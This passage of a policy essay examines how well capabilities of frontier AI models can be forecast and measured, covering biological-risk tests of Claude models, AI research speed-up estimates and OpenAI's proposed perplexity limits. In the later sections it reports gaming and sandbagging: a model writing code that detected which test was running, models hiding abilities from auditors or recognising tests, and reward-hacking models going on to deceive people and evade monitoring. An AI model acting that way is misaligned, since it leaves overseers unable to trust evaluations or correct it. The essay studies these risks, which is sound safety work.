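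Because this forecast used results from the run itself, a developer could make one like it for an official who reviews training at set points, but not for one who decides before the run begins. The ceiling also depended on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and some recipes that looked better in short runs turned out worse in long ones. A developer that improves its recipe after making a forecast has to redo the forecast. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also predicted final results from early training, and used smaller models to predict how efficiently larger ones would learn.

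It may still be possible to forecast, before reinforcement learning, how capable a model will be after it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where a program can check every move and training takes little compute. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained some of them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles afterwards. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if loss predicted the models' order exactly, rose from 0.93 with little reinforcement learning to 0.99 with a lot. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern.

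This is encouraging because it suggests that the most predictable quantity in AI remains useful after post-training. But the evidence for the ranking comes from small models and puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On harder puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move into the model's top three choices when the pretrained model had given it a probability of less than 5%. A tester who examined only the pretrained model could easily have concluded that it could not find the move. Shen and colleagues and Khatri's team also both used tasks whose answers a program can check, and there is no comparable evidence for skills that a human expert must judge.

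### Forecasting agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how well the best agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, would do at the start of 2026. The researchers used release dates because developers no longer published their training compute. They drew a straight line through the ratings that users had given to successive leading models, extended it, and converted the predicted rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. In a test on 38 older models and six question-and-answer benchmarks, the method's typical error was 9.5 points.

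Around the same time, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of 421 people with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Median of 421 forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
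| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

Both sets of forecasts were a little high on ordinary software work and much too low on hacking, the one skill in the table that regulators treat as dangerous in itself. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that most of their data predated reasoning models, which might make their forecasts too low. Their best guess was that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model did so about a year earlier than they guessed, though it attempted only five of the seven tasks.

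The tools around a model can matter more than any of these errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. A developer forecasting an agent's score therefore also has to forecast what other people will build around the model. An industry-wide trend gives the likely score of the best agent on a certain date, not the result of one developer's next training run.

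### The record of human forecasters

For questions without a trend to extend, regulators would have to rely on judgement. The largest early test of such judgement was a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in their subjects and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

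Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models reached on three benchmarks, while superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%.

The AI Digest's forecasters did better on benchmarks, perhaps because most of them followed the field closely and expected rapid progress. Their record on danger was mixed. They correctly thought it likely that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' hacking ability and autonomy. But they gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. A model could earn the high rating by giving anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, meaningful help with making a weapon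 of one of these kinds. This criterion is very close to the question about the biology graduate and the virus. One event doesn't refute a 30% forecast, but many of the forecasters had specifically doubted that models could help non-experts.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest from the truth over the previous 18 months. AI experts were closer but still expected too little progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel had expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of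 2026, and it did so in April.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial when it represented about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. An official could easily make both mistakes with a low score from a test of dangerous skills.

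Picking the right forecasters is harder than it looks in hindsight. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Company leaders have a good recent record, but they also have a stake in what regulators believe. Few people express as much uncertainty as they should. Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers questions about AI and had them give ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answers. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

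### What a developer could answer

| Question | Evidence before training | Accuracy to expect |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute will the run use? | The training plan | Within 30%, the margin that the EU allows |
| What will its loss be on a given text? | Small runs with the same data and method | High, though OpenAI gave no figure |
| What will it score on a test that smaller models partly pass? | Test runs with at least a hundredth of the compute | About 2 to 6 points from a nearby run, worse from a distant one |
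| What will it score after reinforcement learning? | Earlier models with the same recipe | Good for ranking models, unproven for exact scores |
| How well will it work as an agent? | The trend across other companies' models | 6 to 16 points off after a year, in the two cases above with percentage scores |
| Could it help a biology graduate make a virus? | Expert judgement and the results of weaker models | Unknown, and past forecasts were too low |
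| Will it have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test? | None | None |

The first three answers are good enough that an official could check them afterwards and hold the developer responsible for careless ones. The next two are useful as ranges. An honest developer could answer the virus question with a probability and the reasons for it, but it has no record of similar forecasts to show how far to trust the number.

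A developer can support a comparison more easily than an absolute claim. It can often show from test runs that its model will be weaker than one that has been on sale for a year, even if it cannot predict either model's exact score. Officials can then check what the older model has proved able to do. This approach suits the European rebuttal well, but it doesn't help a developer at the frontier, which has no stronger model to compare with and whose small test runs are least informative about new abilities.

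## Measuring dangerous capabilities once a model exists

Once a model exists, its developer can test it instead of relying on forecasts. Testing should make it easier to determine whether a model could help a biology graduate make a virus, a question on which forecasters have a poor record. Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, is one of the best-documented attempts. The company ran automated tests, brought in biosecurity experts and held a trial with human participants, but still could not determine whether the model could provide that help. It released the model with the safeguards it had designed for models that can.

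No law required this. Anthropic was following its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The company judges its own compliance. Although the policy also covers training, the decision about Opus 4 concerned the model's release and the security of its weights.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy links levels of protection to capability thresholds. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses the threshold for level 3 if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crosses the threshold for level 4 if it can substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons that could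 cause pandemics. It ran no chemical tests of its own, and an agency of the US Department of Energy ran the nuclear tests and gave the company only high-level results.

Anthropic's system card, the report it published with the model, describes two kinds of test. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is below a threshold, while a high score on a rule-in test shows that it has crossed one. Anthropic mostly used rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need trials with people and are much harder to run.

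| Test | Line that Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People planning how to acquire a weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks for an AI agent | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, like the previous model |
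| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | No complete success |

The trial with people came closest to testing whether a model would help someone acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring one. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. Every participant made critical errors.

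Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to rule out the ability. That caution was reasonable, because the ratio would have been 2.86 if the control group had averaged 22%. If there were nine people in each group and the 13 points are a standard deviation, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

The trial was no better suited to proving that the answer was yes. Anthropic associated a ratio of 5 with significant additional risk, but the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. A yes would have had to come from the company's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8.

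The rest of the evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task and between the lines on the other. It beat experts on one fewer weapons question than its predecessor had, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

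### Safeguards without a verdict

The test results were only part of the reason for the stricter safeguards. After releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to apply level 3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet shown they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to get practice in running them. When the results came in, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 required them. It said it was still evaluating the model and might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

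The protections included tighter security against theft of the weights. They also included classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic expected some false alarms and a moderate increase in computing costs.

A regulator could adopt the same rule for a developer that does not know whether its model is dangerous, and require the safeguards that a dangerous model would need. Wrongly assuming that a model is dangerous would then do much less harm than refusing permission, since people could still use the model. But the rule works only as well as the safeguards do. Testers had already found a few potentially effective ways around Anthropic's classifiers, and the company then worked to close them.

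OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer. It rated the model "high" for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Like Anthropic, which could not show that its model lacked dangerous capabilities, OpenAI chose the stricter safeguards.

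Few developers had comparable evidence at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

### The answers in 2026

Anthropic now answers yes to the question about the biology graduate. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company calls this level CB-1. This finding did not prevent a release, but it affects who may use which version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and hacking safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

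The harder question is now whether a model crosses CB-2, the threshold that concerns new kinds of weapon. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not, but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either.

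By then the threshold had changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the new wording, since it thinks the scarcity of expertise limits the development of new weapons. But from Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 in June, the model seems to meet the old threshold. When a developer changes a threshold as its models approach it, a finding that a model falls below the threshold becomes much less informative, even if the new threshold is better.

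A new model is easier to judge when it is no more capable than an existing one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) could start from the finding that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale.

### Why "no" is harder to establish than "yes"

A single success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean only that the testers did not bring the ability out. Testers can also miss an ability by chance. If a model succeeds 9% of the time, it will fail every attempt in about one of every seventeen tests of thirty attempts. Even that low success rate matters, because an attacker who can recognise a success needs only one.

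The result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic gave Opus 4 specialised tools, revised the prompts after failures and used versions trained not to refuse. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when only the best of thirty answers to each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. That reasoning is sensible for a novice but less so for a trained biologist. On one of the virology tasks, the ordinary version of the model did better than the version trained not to refuse.

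Once every new model passes a test, the test can also no longer show how much more dangerous the latest one is. Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts on the virology questions with images, so a higher score for Opus 4 gave little new information. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 predecessor of Mythos 5, gives scores of 79% to 100% for several models on the long virology tasks, around or above the score that was supposed to show a model had the ability. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, found no new automated test for that threshold since May, although newer models had arrived.

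Trials with people remain useful for longer, but they can also mislead. In the Mythos Preview trial, the control group's average score was 0.27 and the best group's was 0.68, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio for Opus 4 a year earlier was almost the same, although Mythos Preview was far more capable. The two trials used different tasks, so their ratios are not comparable. The number of critical errors was more informative, since participants averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6.

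It is also hard to recruit a control group for such trials once people depend on AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, was measuring how much AI speeds up software work by having developers do some tasks without it. Developers increasingly held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the measured speed-up was probably too low.

### From a written plan to a laboratory

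Someone who can write a better plan may still be unable to make a virus. Anthropic acknowledged that its trial left out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, and said it was unsure how gains in the trial would carry over to the real world. Experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters.

The strongest direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomised laboratory trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks, and so few people completed the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, models from the same period as Opus 4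 helped far less in the laboratory than they had on written tasks.

That result is reassuring about novices in 2025, but it gives little reassurance about later models or about people with laboratory training. A regulator also could not run an eight-week trial for each release at the current pace. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 by September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Tests can also overstate an ability. Some of Anthropic's computational biology tasks were meant to measure how well models analyze new pathogens, but models could score well by finding the answers in published papers. METR (2025) found that an agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review.

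### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test measures only how a model behaves during the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues studied whether models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as one or the other. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for random guessing.

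The models in this study recognised tests when asked directly, which does not show that they would behave differently in them. But a model can adapt to a test without anyone asking it to. Anthropic describes a programming case in which Opus 4 wrote code that checked which test was running and returned the error that test expected. The code was meant to pass, but a model could use the same information to fail deliberately and appear weak.

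Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) measured how well testers could detect it. One team prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Further training was the most effective remedy, and a single correct example was enough to restore the hidden performance. This supports Hubinger's view that training can correct a model that fails on purpose. However, the training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The training also requires a correct example, which testers may not have for a task that no one has done before.

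No one has shown that the models in Anthropic's biology tests deliberately underperformed, but the company does not rule it out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that its models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

In autumn 2026 the most disputed capability was accelerating AI research. When Anthropic tested Opus 4, it asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The company's researchers agreed that it could not, and the model solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard programming problems, below the threshold of half. By 2026 Anthropic was asking how much faster its whole research effort had become. No single test can answer that, because the speed of research depends on the company's staff, chips and working methods as well as the model.

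Anthropic's first attempts at measurement relied partly on staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the breadth and wording of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such things.

The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it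 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was defensible as worded, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would have thought the company was safely below a line it had nearly reached or already passed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

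METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. Over eleven weeks it had examined training data, staffing records and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

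| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of a combined benchmark score | 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Informal staff polls about their own work | About 12 times |

The figure from the staff polls is so much higher partly because the polls measure something different from the other rows. If programming takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it twelve times faster, the whole project finishes only 1.85 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Faster experiments can also fail to produce anything useful.

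METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the effect on messier work is unclear. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

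Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers accelerate, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

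Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that this threshold appeared to have "already been crossed", in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a post quoted by Brinsa, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

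A threshold that depends on an exact speed-up is hard to apply when the evidence is this uncertain. Developers could instead be required to adopt stricter precautions as soon as they can no longer rule out that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic similarly adopted stricter precautions for Opus 4 while its evidence was still ambiguous.

### What a truthful answer looks like

An honest developer in 2025 could not have answered the virus question with a yes or a no. For Opus 4, a truthful answer would have been roughly, "People wrote much better plans with the model's help than with the internet alone, but every plan contained critical errors. We tested a version without safeguards and gave it these tools [list]. We did not test laboratory work. We cannot rule out that the model would give significant help, so we are treating it as if it would." A developer in 2026 could replace the last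 sentence with a yes for known weapons, but would still have to hedge about new ones.

Such an answer is longer than a regulator might like, but an inspector could check every part of it, whereas a bare "no" would leave only the developer's sincerity to check. With the longer answer, the inspector could ask for the transcripts, repeat the tests with better tools, or compare the threshold with the previous year's.

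Outside access has already improved these answers by giving outsiders information they could not have learned from the finished model alone. METR's reading of the private August report showed how close "not yet" was to "roughly two". Data on unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. In 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist from METR about the conditions under which METR had tested GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

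Anthropic gave this access voluntarily and could decline requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not test them itself. METR did not publish its view of the July models until sixteen weeks after the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had released newer ones. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in overseeing the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not asked for one.

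Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that rivals might learn from the details, which does not apply to a regulator that can keep them confidential. Officials could receive the full evidence and publish only their conclusions, as METR did. Unlike METR, they could have the power to demand the parts a company would prefer to withhold. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the unredacted report. Officials would still have to interpret the evidence, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen all of it, were still unsure what much of it meant.

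## The 2026 proposal to set limits by how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, the month METR published its assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI suggested measuring progress much more simply, by how well a newly trained model predicts text. Developers would agree on a limit based on this score and not pass it until they could show adequate safeguards. The proposal is for an agreement between companies and is not part of any law. It would cover the development of models, including their training, as well as their release.

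### A limit and a condition for passing it

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the first version of the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity (a measure of prediction error) and other measurements. They would stay below each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects today's main methods of auditing models to become less reliable.

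Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the idea more broadly on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argue people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

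The proposal calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

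Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. Models already predict text better than people do, so human performance is not a useful reference point on the scale, and perplexity cannot show whether human ability has increased.

### Calculating perplexity

To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the remaining steps. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results, which gives the loss per token in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

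loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the four correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.11 and 1.61. Their average, the loss, is about 0.95, which gives a perplexity of about 2.58. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.58 equally likely tokens.

A loss of 1.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.72, and a loss of 0.9 to about 2.46. Researchers mostly quote the loss, also called log-perplexity, and so do OpenAI and Anthropic.

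### What the companies would have to fix

Two companies can compare their losses only if they use the same text, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. OpenAI uses its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. In a conversation excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff called this code a very good test because they knew it was not public. Rivals cannot use it, because they have no access to it. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply, Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

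The companies would also have to agree on how to count tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 6,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200 nats:

| | Tokens in the passage | Loss per token | Perplexity | Loss per character |
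|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,200 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 1,600 | 0.75 | 2.12 | 0.20 |

Model B looks far more advanced and might exceed a limit that Model A was far from reaching. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that this adjustment would not be hard. They are right that it is easy to calculate, but a written rule would still have to include it.

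Memorised text distorts the score too. If a model has memorised a tenth of the test and predicts that part perfectly, a loss of 1.0 on the rest becomes 0.9 overall. The rule would also have to specify how much preceding text the model may see. It would probably be simplest for an outside body to keep a stock of fresh, unpublished text and run every company's models on it.

### OpenAI's loss record

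OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Alongside Pachocki's post, it published the losses of its base models (models as they are after pretraining) from GPT-3.5 onwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although they appeared almost three years apart. The loss then began to fall quickly, and models started solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76.

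Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of roughly 2. He says he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the published losses of 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a rate four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work.

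The acceleration is surprising because scaling laws predict diminishing returns. It would also leave companies little time to negotiate a limit between 0.76 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

How far to trust the curve is less clear. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also be a problem. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, and the later acceleration would look sharper. Anthropic's curve gives some independent support. METR thinks Anthropic's loss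 also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Two indices that combine many benchmark results, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching acceleration in 2026. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested a reason, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis. Models also differ in how much they gain from producing more output, such as longer reasoning, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have improved that skill and the base model's loss at different times.

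### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. He objects to basing a limit on loss but calls it an excellent research tool, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

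He argues first that loss misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. His evidence compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The pattern also appears on Epoch AI's public index, where o1 and o3 score about 143 and 147. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

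In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both speed-ups. OpenAI's loss barely moved during its speed-up, so a limit on loss would have missed it.

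Pachocki has a partial answer, because he thinks developers' other methods mostly draw on intelligence that comes from pretraining. The chess experiments described earlier support this view, since the models with lower loss also did better after the same reinforcement learning. OpenAI never trained GPT-4.5 to reason at length, as it did o3, and with that training GPT-4.5 might well have overtaken o3. Loss may therefore be a better guide to what a model could become than to what it can do now, which would help an official decide early whether to let development continue. But if the limit applied to loss alone, a developer whose model was just within it could add as much reinforcement learning as it liked.

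Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is, so it could choose a tokenizer that produces fewer tokens, or train without the kind of code that the test contains. The AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that a company could sabotage its score on a particular dataset, but thought most other measures were even easier to game. Testing on secret text of many kinds would help, because a model that did badly on all of it would probably be weaker.

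The third objection is that if a limit held back pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can reward tricks that the developers did not intend. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese technology columnist 极客慢生活 (2026) recounts Anthropic's November 2025 finding that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. This is the most serious of the three objections, because a limit that worked exactly as written could still make models less safe.

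Companies could also develop better training methods while they stayed below a limit. Stein-Perlman warned that these methods would keep accumulating, and that a pause might end suddenly if China stole them. He preferred to cap the computing power used for research or to delay the use of new models, as California's SB 27 would do.

### Several measures instead of one

OpenAI has answered Kaplan's main objections only indirectly. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki repeated that "we must establish a stopping point". His original wording, "perplexity and other measurements", allows an index that includes the effects of reinforcement learning. The two companies' positions are therefore closer than their essays suggest, although OpenAI has not said which other measurements it would accept.

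Kaplan wants a combination of measures covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays includes such outside checks. Without them, each company would be assessing itself with a test that nobody else could see.

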